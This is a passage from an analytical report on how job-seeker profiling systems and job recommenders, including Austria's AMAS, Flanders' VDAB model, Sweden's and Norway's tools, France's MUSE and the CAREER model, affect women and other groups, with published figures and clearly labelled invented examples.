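The model's predictions were correct for 67 per cent of the people in the test set. Only about a third of the test set reached 90 days of work, so predicting that nobody would find work would have been about as accurate. When the model predicted that someone would find work, it was right half the time, whereas the AMS's documentation reports 73 per cent for this model. It identified only 15 per cent of the people who found work, and the other 85 per cent would have stayed eligible for the full range of support.

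Young women were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find work. The model exaggerated this gap, placing women in the high group 19 points more often than men. Achterhold and colleagues report differences and rates rather than head counts, but the whole numbers below reproduce all their published rates for the model at this threshold.

| Test set (counts worked out from the published rates) | Women | Men |
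|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 118 |
| Found 90 days' work | 33 | 35 |
| Placed in the high group | 18 | 2 |
| In the high group, and found work | 8 | 2 |
| In the high group, but didn't find work | 10 | 0 |

Among people who didn't find work, the model wrongly predicted that about 19 per cent of the women and practically none of the men would find it, so everyone it misjudged in this way was probably a woman. The software that the researchers used scores such gaps as favouring women because it treats a prediction of work as the good result, but under the AMS's plans that prediction would have meant less help.

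Only about 20 of the 204 people in the test set were predicted to find work. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as wide as 18 of 86 women against 2 of 118 men. The size of the gap is much less certain, because three more men above the threshold would have more than doubled the men's share. Two men with a prediction of work are also too few to compare how reliable the predictions were for women and men.

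### Why the direction reversed

AMAS's adult model instead placed men in the high group nearly twice as often as women. This contrast arises partly because young women in Vienna did find work more often than young men. Achterhold and colleagues suggest education as a possible reason, and warn that women may take more short-term jobs, which would make their prospects look better than they are.

The young-adult model also differs in that it gives women a bonus of 0.20 and has no feature for days worked. Its large deduction for care obligations affects only mothers, and few women under 25 have children.

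A difference of 0.20 can matter a great deal near the threshold. Consider a 22-year-old man with a vocational qualification who works in services, has no health problem or earlier AMS case, and lives in a district of type 4:

z = −0.30 + 0.29 (age) + 1.10 (education) − 0.34 (district) − 0.15 (start of the case) = 0.60

His score is 65 per cent, just too low for the high group. A childless woman with the same record has a z of 0.80 and a score of 69 per cent, which puts her in the high group. If many of the young men with the best records just fell short, a modest weight could have produced a very lopsided group.

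The audit's scores are right if these weights are natural logarithms, as seems likely. If they are base-10 logarithms and the audit used them unconverted, the man's correct score would be about 80 per cent and the woman's about 86, which would put both in the high group.

This problem alone is unlikely to explain the gap. For comparison, Achterhold and colleagues trained an ordinary logistic regression on the Viennese data, without the published weights, and it produced a wider gap than the AMAS reconstruction. It placed women in the high group 30 percentage points more often than men. Among people who didn't find work, it wrongly predicted work for women 23 percentage points more often than for men.

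About 28 per cent of the 678 people had taken part in an AMS-funded measure in the previous four years, which complicates the results a little. When the researchers left them out, the model ranked people slightly better but classified 62 per cent correctly instead of 67. The data don't cover support received between the two interviews, so some of those who found work may have had help that the model could not take into account.

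### Simulations on German records

Kern and colleagues had far more data, and tested their models on 86,692 unemployment spells from 2015 as well as on the 2016 spells. Varying the models, training years, features and selection rules gave them 48 sets of predictions for each test year. A woman who was selected would normally get more help.

The models selected women's and men's spells at similar rates in 2015, unlike in 2016, when the gaps described earlier reached seven percentage points. The underlying pattern may have changed between the years, so a single audit before launch would not be enough.

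Kern and colleagues found the predictions about as accurate for women as for job seekers overall. One of their two measures was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of long-term spells of unemployment that a model correctly identifies and the share of shorter spells that it correctly leaves out. Two models can have the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of error. For example, a model that gets 70 per cent of women's long-term spells and 60 per cent of their shorter ones right has the same balanced accuracy as one with those figures swapped.

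The seven-point gap in 2016 corresponds to selecting roughly 29 per cent of women's spells and 22 per cent of men's, and it must have come with another inequality. Of all the spells this model selected, 29.6 per cent became long-term. If that figure was the same for both sexes, the model identified about 64 per cent of women's long-term spells but only 53 per cent of men's, so men who needed help were more likely to miss out. If it identified equal shares of women's and men's long-term spells, about 26 per cent of the women's spells it selected became long-term, compared with 32 per cent of the men's, so more of the help for women went to people who would have left the register anyway.

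The gaps by nationality were much wider. The table shows how many percentage points more (+) or less (−) often each group's spells became long-term in 2016, and how often Kern and colleagues' gradient-boosting model selected them.

| Group | Became long-term | Highest 25% of risks | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +1 | +7 | −3 |
| Non-Germans | −2 | −12 | +23 |
| Non-German women | +2 | 0 | +13 |
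| Non-German men | −5 | −17 | +25 |

A check for women as a whole would miss how the models treated foreign women. The high-risk rule selected more women, but foreign women gained nothing from this, even though they were slightly more likely than their comparison group to become long-term unemployed. Under a rule that targets people at medium risk, as Austria's did, the models selected foreign women far more often. The models also missed more of foreigners' actual long-term unemployment spells under the high-risk rules and fewer under the medium-risk rule.

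The middle rule also treated similar cases less consistently. Kern and colleagues measured how far each prediction agreed with those for the five most similar spells, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Gradient boosting scored 0.93 when it selected the top tenth but only 0.77 when it selected the middle half. Some of that drop is expected because two random decisions agree 82 per cent of the time if a service selects one person in ten, but only 50 per cent of the time if it selects half of them. In addition, the middle rule has two thresholds at which similar people can receive different decisions.

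### Flanders

The Flemish employment service, VDAB, uses a random forest whose data include people's clicks when they browse vacancies on its website. Desiere and Struyven compared its predictions of who would be unemployed for more than six months with those of a simple rule. According to Kern and colleagues, the model was more accurate than the rule but also more unequal. Migrants, disabled people and older people were all more often wrongly predicted to stay unemployed.

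Desiere and Struyven express this inequality as a ratio of error rates. If the model wrongly predicts long unemployment for 20 per cent of migrants who find work and 10 per cent of other people who do, the ratio is 2. Rates of 2 and 1 per cent would give the same ratio, although the errors would affect far fewer people. According to summaries by Kern and colleagues and by Achterhold and colleagues, the study compared people by origin, disability and age, so it can't show whether the Flemish model treats women and men equally.

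Later accounts differ on how the threshold affects the result. Kern and colleagues wrote in a 2021 paper that inequality was greatest at low thresholds, but in a 2024 paper that it was greatest at the most restrictive ones. Slides on the Flemish model in Maynooth University's *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* support the 2021 version, mentioning low accuracy and high discrimination "for low values of the threshold".

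The choice of threshold matters in Flanders because most people's scores are low. According to Belga News Agency's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance of finding*, the model gave only 18 per cent of 213,429 job seekers a better than even chance of work within six months, so a threshold of 50 per cent would class more than four in five as unlikely to find work soon. VDAB has also introduced a dashboard that displays job seekers' efforts to find work. Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025) studied how such tools change whom the service considers vulnerable.

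### Sweden

The clearest evidence on gender from a system in use comes from Sweden. The public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, uses a statistical tool to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work on their own. It uses these estimates to help decide whom to offer *rusta och matcha* ("equip and match"), a service in which independent providers help people find work or education.

In an interim report on the service, Arbetsförmedlingen found that foreign-born women did worse than foreign-born men whom the original tool had rated as having similar job chances. The difference remained in a regression that controlled for several background characteristics. The tool may have overestimated these women's chances, but less effective support or employers' preference for men could also explain the difference.

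The service introduced a revised tool with the second version of *rusta och matcha* in spring 2023. Its own evaluation that year found no apparent systematic differences between women and men in how well predictions matched outcomes. This is a useful test of reliability, but equal average reliability can hide errors within each sex. If a tool overestimated foreign-born women's chances and underestimated Swedish-born women's by the same amount, the errors could cancel out in the figures for women as a whole.

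Women received 47 per cent of new places in 2022, about the same as their share of registered job seekers. After the forecast improved, women's share of places gradually fell to 44 per cent. Arbetsförmedlingen attributes part of the fall to the old tool's overestimates. The revised tool accounts more accurately for how long people have been registered, and it now classifies a group of foreign-born women as too far from the labour market for the service. These women are supposed to receive more intensive support instead.

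Correcting an error in women's forecasts moved some women out of a service. That may have been right for them, particularly since an evaluation of the service's first version found that it did little more for either sex than the agency's usual support. The correction made the forecasts more reliable but lowered women's share of participants, so judging it by only one of these measures would miss the other effect. Arbetsförmedlingen had internal targets for women's share, 46 per cent in 2022 and 47 per cent in 2023, but dropped them from 2024. It still monitors the figures by sex.

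Results for women and men taking part have become more similar. In 2024, 28 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men went on to work or study lasting at least three months. Arbetsförmedlingen considers the smaller gender gap in the new version reasonable, since fewer women with overestimated chances now take part. This change in who takes part doesn't show that the service has become better at helping women.

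The agency also found a problem with the programme's rules, which no check of the tool's predictions would have revealed. The rules allow only full-time participation, so participants who find part-time or hourly work have to leave. Nearly 7,000 have left for this reason since April 2023, and 56 per cent of them were women. Arbetsförmedlingen plans to ask the government to change the rules.

### Norway

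Norway's system sorts people by fixed rules instead of a trained model. Under NAV's algorithm, people are expected to manage by themselves if they have completed at least compulsory school, have education recognised in Norway, have worked at least six months in a row during the past year, and report no health problems or other obstacles. Advisers then make their own assessment. People expected to manage by themselves get little or no follow-up.

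NAV compared both judgements with what happened to about 61,000 people aged 30 to 59 in the year after they registered. More than half of those expected to manage were not in stable work a year later.

| | Algorithm | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to manage, as a share of everyone | 38% | 60% |
| In stable work, among those expected to manage | 47% | 45% |
| Expected to manage, among those who reached stable work | 53% | 77% |
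| Expected to manage, among those who stayed mostly without work | 22% | 43% |

The last three rows are calculated from shares that NAV published. Advisers recognised more of the people who reached stable work than the algorithm did, mainly because they expected far more people to manage. NAV suggests that advisers may be better at recognising these people, but the advisers' expectations were no more reliable than the algorithm's. Advisers were also twice as likely as the algorithm to expect someone to manage who then stayed mostly without work.

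NAV cautions against using these figures to judge either, because neither was meant to predict stable work as the study defines it. The algorithm has never had a measurable target outcome. NAV proposes to replace it with a model that predicts stable work from people's income history and reason for registering.

The published comparison covers women and men together, and a breakdown by sex would depend heavily on how stable work is defined. NAV's definition requires monthly pay of about the lowest full-time wage in Norwegian collective agreements. A mother who finds a permanent job at 60 per cent of full-time hours could easily earn less than that. If she later registered again, the proposed model's inputs would also include her lower pay, as part of her income history, but not her sex or whether she has children.

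## From score to support, and back into the data

A forecast affects a jobseeker only when a rule links it to courses, subsidies and appointments. The same score can help or harm a woman, depending on the rule.

### When a lower score helps

Where a service uses profiling as an early warning, a lower job-chance score brings more help. Under AMAS, a lower score brought more help only if it moved a client from the high group to the middle group. Eppel and colleagues report that the AMS planned to offer the high group no training, course-fee grants, wage subsidies or even vocational orientation. Clients who dropped from the middle group to the low group largely lost access to training and subsidies.

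The AMS guide for advisers describes the outside counselling planned for the low group. Clients had to attend an information day, but the later appointments were voluntary. Those who joined would see their AMS adviser less often, and those who declined would have at least one appointment every four months. Advisers would still send them vacancies.

An error in the score could therefore hurt or help, depending on how the system used the score. If a woman's true long-term chance is 27 per cent and the model estimates 24, AMAS would drop her into the low group, while an early-warning system would move her up the queue.

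The AMAS rules seem to have favoured women at the start of a case. In the 2018 figures from Holl and colleagues, 74 per cent of women's cases with complete records were in the middle range, which brought the most support, compared with 58 per cent of men's. This advantage may not have lasted. After two years of unemployment, 65 per cent of cases with complete records were in the low range, but there is no published breakdown by sex for that stage.

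Some women would also have qualified for support whatever their score because they belonged to one of the AMS's priority groups. For wage subsidies, these groups include women aged 45 and over, men aged 50 and over, and people returning to work after a family break. A returning mother in the low group could therefore still have qualified for a subsidy, though eligibility didn't guarantee one.

### The dispute over who gains

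*Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reports that Johannes Kopf, a member of the AMS board, defended the system that year without denying that the algorithm was discriminatory. He said that the AMS had committed half of its resources to supporting women and that women were underrepresented in the low group.

The second claim seems at first to conflict with the 2018 figures, in which 5 per cent of women's cases and 3 per cent of men's were in the low range.

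Both can be true, because the 2018 figures describe new cases with complete records, while Kopf was probably talking about everyone on the register. Kontrast.at, a website linked to the Social Democrats, cites AMS board papers under which about 120,000 of 340,000 unemployed people, or 35 per cent, would have been in the low group in 2017. Among new cases with complete records, the share was 4 per cent. Most of the low group must therefore have been people with long spells of unemployment or gaps in their records. If more men than women had long spells, men could outnumber women in the low group even though women were more likely to start there, as in this invented register.

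| Invented register | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Newly registered | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of them in the low group | 3% | 5% |
| Registered for two years | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of them in the low group | 65% | 65% |
| Share of everyone in the low group | 31% | 25% |

Other evidence fits this explanation. The AMS had told the ombud that being a woman raised the score in long spells. In Eppel and colleagues' reconstruction, women's share was highest in the middle group. That doesn't quite prove Kopf right, because women could still be overrepresented in the low group if the high group contained very few of them.

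A favourable average for women would not answer the critics' main concern, which is about women with several disadvantages at once. Allhutter and colleagues give the example of a 51-year-old woman with a "migration background". In the published equation, the steadily employed young man from the earlier examples has a short-term score of 68 per cent. A woman over 50 from outside the EU who has worked less than 75 per cent of the time, but whose record otherwise matches his, has a z of:

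0.75 − 0.14 (woman) − 0.70 (age) − 0.05 (citizenship) − 0.74 (few days worked) = −0.88

Her score is 29 per cent. It would be 32 per cent without the deduction for being a woman, so most of her disadvantage comes from age and work history.

Allhutter and colleagues object that discrimination on several grounds doesn't simply add up like this. The objection applies more to the equation than to AMAS's table of success rates, but the table would reproduce any extra disadvantage that older migrant women face.

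They also note that the AMS reported a high proportion of refugees in the low group. The published figures don't break the low group down by sex combined with origin or age, so women could have gained on average while mothers, older women or migrant women lost.

### What the budget target guaranteed

Kopf's other argument was about support funding for women. According to Eppel and colleagues, the AMS had to spend at least half of its support budget, excluding earmarked funds, on women between 2016 and 2019. Kontrast.at reports that the labour minister, Beate Hartinger-Klein, dropped this requirement but the AMS's governing board kept to it for 2019. The next target was to give women a share of funding 3.5 percentage points above their share of the unemployed. A speaker in the Nationalrat (2021), the lower house of parliament, defended this as "positive discrimination". In 2020, women received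 51 per cent of the support budget, according to the AMS (2021).

So the target became looser but remained in place, and it probably protected women as a group. However, it does not govern how the money is divided among women, so the AMS could meet it by paying for courses for women in the middle group while women in the low group got very little.

It also leaves open what kind of support women get. The table uses Eppel and colleagues' figures, which show women's share of each kind of support in 2018, when women made up 45.2 per cent of eligible people. The spending figures are for 2020.

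| Support | Women's share | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for course fees | 59.2% | €1,100 |
| Jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects | 51.9% | €7,829 to €9,200 |
| Training commissioned by the AMS | 50.7% | About €3,000 (all commissioned courses) |
| Wage subsidies | 46.6% | €4,450 |

Women were most overrepresented in the cheapest of the four. A headcount would therefore overstate how much of the money reached them.

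### Whether support worked in the low group

Eppel and colleagues tested the AMS's belief that courses and subsidised jobs did too little for people with poor prospects. They studied people who began one of the four kinds of support between 2014 and 2017, before AMAS could affect who received it. They used their reconstruction of the model to work out which group it would have put each person in.

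For each month, the researchers compared people who started a kind of support with unemployed people who received none that month. They used each person's records to estimate the probability of getting support, then matched people who had similar probabilities and had been unemployed for about as long. The records covered education, health, earlier support, contacts with the AMS and 15 years of work history. People who received support later stayed in the comparison group, because excluding them would have skewed it towards people who found work quickly.

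Jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects raised later employment slightly more in the low group than in the middle group, although the raw success rates suggest the opposite. Three years after starting such a job, 24.0 per cent of participants in the low group and 43.1 per cent in the middle group were in unsubsidised work. Matched comparison groups reached 18.4 and 38.7 per cent without the programme, so it added 5.6 percentage points in the low group and 4.4 in the middle group. Eppel and colleagues suspect that the AMS based its view on the raw success rates.

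The next table shows how many days of unsubsidised work each kind of support added.

| Extra days of unsubsidised work | Middle group, 3 years | Low group, 3 years | Middle group, 5 years | Low group, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies (upper estimate) | +235 | +273 | – | – |
| Social enterprises and non-profit projects | −7 | +29 | +27 | +62 |
| Grants for course fees | +40 | +45 | +64 | +64 |
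| Training commissioned by the AMS | +3 | +4 | +40 | +22 |

Wage subsidies and social-enterprise jobs clearly did more for the low group than for the middle group. The wage-subsidy figures are too high for both groups because they include people whom employers would have hired without the money. An earlier study put that share at 52 per cent. Eppel and colleagues expect it to be higher in the middle group, so correcting for it would probably strengthen the result.

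The AMS has a better case on training. Over five years, a course added almost twice as many days of work in the middle group as in the low group. If a course cost €3,000 per person in both groups, each extra day would cost about €75 in the middle group and €136 in the low group. Eppel and colleagues accept that moving training places to the middle group might save money. But people in the low group worked so little without support that their gain was larger in percentage terms (7.4 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent in the middle group).

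These results have limits. The groups come from a reconstruction with altered thresholds, and the five-year figures cover only people who started in 2014. The study also didn't evaluate the new counselling service, so it can't show whether the service achieves similar results at lower cost, as the AMS hoped. Matching works only if the records include the factors that affect both who takes a course and who finds work. If mothers with childcare were more likely to start a course, and the records didn't show who had it, the estimated effect of the course would include some of the effect of childcare.

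### Results for women and returners

Women and men benefited about equally from training, course-fee grants and wage subsidies, but social-enterprise jobs helped men somewhat more. For both, wage subsidies and social-enterprise jobs had larger effects in the low group than in the middle group, while training added more percentage points in the middle group.

Women returning to work after a family break gained about as much from training as women in general, and tended to gain more from course-fee grants and wage subsidies. Eppel and colleagues had too few comparable people to estimate effects for returners within the low and middle groups. The results give no reason to think support is wasted on returners, but they can't show whether returners with very low scores benefit as much as those with middling scores.

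The study may also understate what support does for younger women, because it doesn't count parental leave from a job as employment.

Training also helped keep people in the labour force, which matters for women who might otherwise give up looking for work. Three years after starting a course, 13.7 per cent of participants were outside the labour force, compared with 17.4 per cent of the comparison group. The figures cover both sexes, but they suggest that withdrawing training would push some people out of the labour force and keep others unemployed for longer.

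### The feedback loop

Allhutter and colleagues warn that AMAS could reinforce the inequalities in its own data. The loop would work like this:

1. A woman gets a low score because earlier clients with similar records rarely found work.
2. The AMS offers her less training or no subsidised job.
3. She works fewer days than she would have with support.
4. Her own record gets worse, and the training data gain another failure for someone with her features.
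5. If she registers again, or someone like her registers, the score is lower.

This is an argument about how the system could behave. Allhutter and colleagues did not measure whether it behaved that way. WIFO's results make the third step plausible, since support raised employment in the low group. The strength of the fourth step depends on how AMAS used the record.

An extra 62 days of work would probably have had little effect on a woman's own score. People in the low group had worked an average of 472 days in the previous five years, about a quarter of the time, so 62 more would rarely have moved anyone above AMAS's 75 per cent cut-off. A long spell of unemployment could affect the score more, because the published equation subtracts 0.80 for an earlier case of 180 days or more.

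The effect through the training data could be larger, particularly near a threshold. In this invented example, support raises the long-term success rate of both women and men by eight percentage points, and half of each group receive it. Groups with a success rate below 25 per cent then lose all support.

| Invented long-term success rates | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without support | 22% | 24% |
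| With support | 30% | 32% |
| When half receive support | 26% | 28% |
| In a weak year for jobs | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Group for the next clients | Low | Middle |
| In later normal years | 22% | 28% |

One weak year widens the gap from two points to six, even though employers treat women and men as they did before. The women's rate then stays at 22 per cent, because nobody in their group gets the support that would raise it. The loop can therefore maintain a disadvantage without increasing it indefinitely.

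The result also depends on the model and the rule for giving support. If the model left out sex and there were equal numbers of women and men, their combined rate in the weak year would be 24.5 per cent. Both groups would lose support, and the gap would return to two percentage points. If the service gave support only to groups with rates below 25 per cent, the women's rate would swing between 22 and 30 per cent, because each time support raised the rate above 25 per cent, the next clients would not get it.

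Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) simulate these dynamics in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*. They assume two groups with different levels of the skills employers want, and an employment service that sees only some of these skills. The service predicts who will find work soon and uses the prediction to target its help. The researchers compare a prediction model that uses group membership as an input with one that doesn't, and follow both over time. They conclude that measuring the long-term trade-offs between fairness goals requires a careful model of the surrounding labour market. The simulation is therefore better evidence that long-term effects need checking than it is of how large those effects would be in Austria.

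The choice of outcome label could reverse part of the loop. In WIFO's results, people who took a training course worked fewer days than the comparison group over the first two years and caught up only in the third. AMAS's long-term label stopped at 24 months, so ending training for the low group might have raised the group's recorded success rate while reducing its employment over five years. Social-enterprise jobs improved the low group's employment within two years, so ending those would more likely have lowered the recorded rate.

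An accurate forecast also doesn't show that support is pointless. Allhutter and colleagues quote Austria's Ombudsman Board, which pointed out that if forecasts of poor chances come true, the AMS has not improved those people's chances. They add that an AMS that wanted to keep its forecasts accurate might have less reason to try to improve them. But in WIFO's figures for social-enterprise jobs, a pessimistic forecast would have been right for 76 per cent of low-group participants, even though the jobs raised the share in work by almost a third.

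### When advisers disagree with the score

Advisers could interrupt the loop by moving a woman to another group, but there is little evidence on how they used this power.

Advisers in the AMS pilot mostly agreed with the computer, but the pilot can't show whether they reached the same view independently or accepted the score. In the other cases, they were more pessimistic than the computer, which Allhutter and colleagues suggest may reflect caution about long-term unemployment rather than prejudice. Under AMAS, such caution would have helped a client moved from the high group to the middle group, but a client moved to the low group could have lost her place on a course.

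Experience in Poland suggests that advisers may rarely override the algorithm. Allhutter and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Niklas and colleagues, which found that Polish advisers hardly ever changed the category their profiling system suggested and grew suspicious of jobseekers who asked how the system had reached its decision. A woman who questioned her score might therefore have made her adviser less sympathetic.

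Disagreeing with the algorithm also takes time, because AMS advisers were supposed to discuss the result with clients and justify any change. The AMS wanted advisers to correct the system's mistakes, but the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?* concludes that AMAS could make counselling more efficient only if advisers routinely accepted most of its classifications.

More overrides would not necessarily narrow the gender gap. An adviser might move a mother up because she has arranged childcare, or down because he assumes she will soon stop looking for work. The pilot results do not show whether advisers treated women and men differently. The social ministry, BMASGK, promised in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that a research institute would observe the system in practice and report regularly. The institute would have needed to count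 moves up and down separately for women and men, and to follow what support each person then received, to show whether advisers were correcting the gap or adding to it.

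## Job recommenders and career models trained on past hires

A job recommender takes a person's profile and returns a list of vacancies. It can influence a career earlier than a job-chance score does, because people can't apply for jobs they never see.

*Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) examined MUSE, a recommender that researchers had developed with the French public employment service. The service wasn't using MUSE to advise job seekers at the time, but the researchers could compare its recommendations with the jobs people applied for and got.

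### From past hires to a ranked list

MUSE's data covered 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million vacancies and 285,992 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region between 2019 and mid-2022. Each job seeker's profile included work experience, skills, CV text, number of children, and the wage, hours and commute the person would accept. The researchers knew each person's sex but did not give it to the model.

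MUSE produces its list in three steps:

1. A fast model compares the profile with the vacancies and keeps the 1,000 that fit best.
2. A second model scores each of these by how likely the match is to end in a hire, using the profile, the vacancy and the distance between home and workplace.
3. MUSE sorts the vacancies by score and shows the highest first.

The researchers trained the second model on pairs of one person and one vacancy. They labelled a pair 1 if the employer had hired that person. For the pairs labelled 0, they drew vacancies at random from the person's 1,000. The model therefore learns which jobs similar people ended up in. If women with shop experience and two children mostly took part-time jobs near home, such jobs will score highly for the next woman with that profile.

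Ranking can magnify a small difference, much as a threshold does. Suppose a woman has a 1.1 per cent chance of being hired for a part-time office job and a 1.0 per cent chance for a better-paid full-time one, while a man's chances are the other way round. Their prospects are almost the same, but she sees the part-time job at the top of her list and he sees the full-time one.

Gender can also affect the ranking through the wording of CVs. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) studied recommendations based on 12 million vacancy texts and 900,000 CVs, and found that women were recommended jobs with significantly lower salaries. Schoenmacker, one of the researchers, told DutchNews.nl (2022) that expressions such as "success oriented" are more common on men's CVs and in descriptions of higher-paid jobs. A model that matches similar texts will therefore tend to match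 men's CVs with higher-paid jobs.

### Gaps in the recommended jobs

MUSE was slightly more accurate for women. In a test on 44,277 later hires, its top 20 recommendations included the job the person got in 36.6 per cent of women's cases and 33.3 per cent of men's. But it recommended different jobs to women and men. The table compares the top recommendations for all the women and men registered in one week of 2022.

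| Women's top recommendation compared with men's | Everyone | Comparable people | Comparable people, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |
| Permanent contract | −4 points | −3 points | −1 point |
| Occupation in which under 20% of job seekers are women | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |

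The wage is probably a rate of pay rather than a monthly total, because working 2.9 fewer hours would alone cut the pay for a 35-hour week by about 8 per cent. If so, the gap in total pay would be closer to 10 per cent than to 2.3 per cent.

For the middle column, Bied and colleagues trained a model to predict job seekers' sex from details such as education, occupation and desired hours. It was right about 88 per cent of the time. They then dropped everyone whose sex the model could predict with more than 95 per cent confidence, because they have too few counterparts of the other sex. This removed about a third of the 358,682 job seekers and nearly halved the gap in male-dominated occupations.

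The last column compares women and men with the same qualifications and search criteria, including desired wage, occupation, hours and commuting time. The researchers used this information to predict sex and the features of the recommended job, then checked whether the errors in predicting sex were related to the errors in predicting the job's features.

The researchers report that 17 per cent of the wage gap remained unexplained. They calculated that figure by dividing the 0.4 per cent in the last column by the 2.3 per cent for everyone, although the two cover different groups. Among comparable people, a quarter of the gap remains (0.4 out of 1.6). The size of the remaining gap also depends on the statistical method. When the researchers used gradient boosting instead of random forests, the remaining wage gap was 1.0 per cent, and the gap in male-dominated occupations was 11 points instead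 of 3. Both methods show gaps in the same direction, but the study doesn't establish how much of the gap stated preferences and qualifications explain.

Even after these controls, women's recommendations also matched their own search criteria less well than men's did. The difference was only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can't be justified as giving women what they asked for.

### Comparison with applications and hires

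The next table covers comparable people who found a job during the test weeks, with the same controls.

| Women compared with men | Jobs they got | Jobs MUSE recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised wage | −1.0% | −0.5% |
| Weekly hours | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Distance from home | −1.7 km | +0.5 km |
| Permanent contract | −3 points | −3 points |
| Occupation in which under 20% of job seekers are women | −14 points | −6 points |

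MUSE reproduced the gaps in pay and contracts with no clear change, and it narrowed the gaps in hours and occupation. Among people with the same stated limits, women took jobs closer to home than men did, but MUSE recommended women jobs slightly further away.

The gap between women and men was about as large in the jobs they applied for as in the jobs they got. The jobs women applied for paid 1.2 per cent less and were 14 percentage points less likely to be in male-dominated occupations. Most of the gap therefore seems to have arisen before employers chose between applicants. Employers may still be partly responsible, because people may not apply where they expect to be rejected. The application figures also include only people who eventually found a job.

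### Preferences and constraints

Suppose a mother limits her search to jobs within 20 minutes of home because the nursery closes at five. The best job within that distance pays €15 an hour, while one 40 minutes away pays €17. A recommender that applies her limit leaves out jobs she can't take. The father sets no limit because she collects the child, so he sees the €17 job. Each list suits the parent who gets it, but together they preserve the pay gap. An analysis like the French one would count the €2 difference as explained by search criteria.

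When a mother sets a maximum commute on a job site, the limit may reflect a preference, a constraint or both, but the recommender receives only the number of minutes. If she chose it because her nursery closed early, and the nursery later stayed open until seven, the limit would keep hiding jobs until she changed it. Bisantis (2026) found that women with French PhDs applied for fewer academic posts than men and over shorter distances, and treats this as a constraint on mobility that contributes to gaps in hiring. A recommender trained on those applications would learn to show women nearby posts.

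Ignoring people's stated limits isn't a good answer either. Bied and colleagues accept that a policymaker may object to passing on preferences that come from social norms. But they warn that people may discard recommendations too far from what they are looking for, which would make the service worse without reducing inequality.

A recommender could instead rank jobs by how much they would benefit the job seeker. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, derive a formula for this from a model of job search:

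value of showing a vacancy = h × −ln(1 − a)

Here a is the probability that the person applies and h is the probability that they are hired if they apply. Suppose one job has a = 40 per cent and h = 5 per cent, and another has the figures reversed. Each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a hire, so a system that predicts hires would rank them equally. The formula gives the first job about 25 per cent more value, because a high chance of applying suggests that the person would gain more from getting it. In two randomised experiments with the French employment service, recommendations based on both preferences and hiring chances did better than those based mainly on one or the other.

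The formula still uses existing hiring chances. If employers hire 20 per cent of the men who apply for a well-paid job but only 10 per cent of equally qualified women, the formula scores the job half as high for a woman as for a man with the same probability of applying, so it ranks lower in her recommendations. This may be sound advice for someone who needs work soon. But if every woman gets it, fewer women apply, and the next model is trained on even fewer examples of women in that job.

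### Careers as sequences of jobs

Other models learn from the order of people's jobs. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) uses one called CAREER, which works much like a language model but with jobs in place of words. It was trained on about 24 million online CVs to predict a person's next job from all their previous ones. For someone who was a banker and then an analyst, for example, it assigns a probability to every possible next occupation, including manager.

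CVs rarely state wages, so the researchers then used a long-running survey of American families to adjust the model to predict pay. They wanted to know how much of the pay gap between women and men remains when their careers are the same.

| Comparison | Women's pay as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 77.5% |
| Same education, years of experience, industry, broad occupation and similar summaries | 88.6% |
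| The same, plus full job history | 90.4% to 93.4% |

The range in the last row comes from three ways of adjusting the model. All three give a smaller unexplained gap than the summaries do, because two people with the same job title and years of experience can have had very different careers. For instance, managers who used to be engineering technicians or computer scientists were 83 per cent male and earned more than other managers.

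A model adjusted only to predict pay can discard details that matter little for its accuracy but differ a lot between women and men, which biases the estimate of the pay gap. In two of the methods, the model was therefore also trained to predict sex. Using full job histories, it scored 0.51 on a measure of how well it predicted sex, compared with 0.14 to 0.31 for the standard regressions. Removing sex from a career model would therefore leave much of the same information in the job history.

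### What "explained" means

To split the gap, the researchers estimate what men with women's career histories would earn:

men's pay − women's pay = (men's pay − pay of men with women's histories) + (pay of men with women's histories − women's pay)

The first bracket is the explained part and the second the unexplained part. The explained part is not necessarily fair. In an invented example, a company employs 100 men and 100 equally able women, and pays managers €30 an hour and everyone else €20. Its directors prefer men, so they promote 50 of the men but only ten of the women. Men then earn €25 on average and women €21. Men with the women's mix of jobs would also earn €21, so job history explains the whole €4 gap, even though discrimination caused all of it.

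The unexplained part of the wage gap isn't a measure of discrimination, since it may reflect differences that the data leave out. In *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers*, a set of slides on related work, Vafa, Blei and Athey state that their decompositions are descriptive and do not attempt to measure discrimination or explain why careers differ.

The slides also show how moves between jobs affected the pay gap among people who were 25 to 35 at the start of a 12-year period and worked full-time at both ends of it. The gap grew by about 5 percentage points. Differences in the jobs that women and men moved into would have added about 12 points, but women's earlier careers had set them up for faster wage growth, which offset most of this. Career breaks explained little of the change, since a version of the model that used only data on when people had been in work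 accounted for less than a fifth of it.

CAREER's developers use it to study wages, not to give career advice, but a platform could easily turn its predictions of the next job into suggestions. If women had tended to move into lower-paid jobs than men from the same starting point, the platform would suggest those jobs to other women, even those who had never taken a career break.

### Audits of live systems

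*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) recounts that Amazon abandoned an experimental CV-screening tool in 2018 after internal audits found gender bias. More recent audits have examined systems in use.

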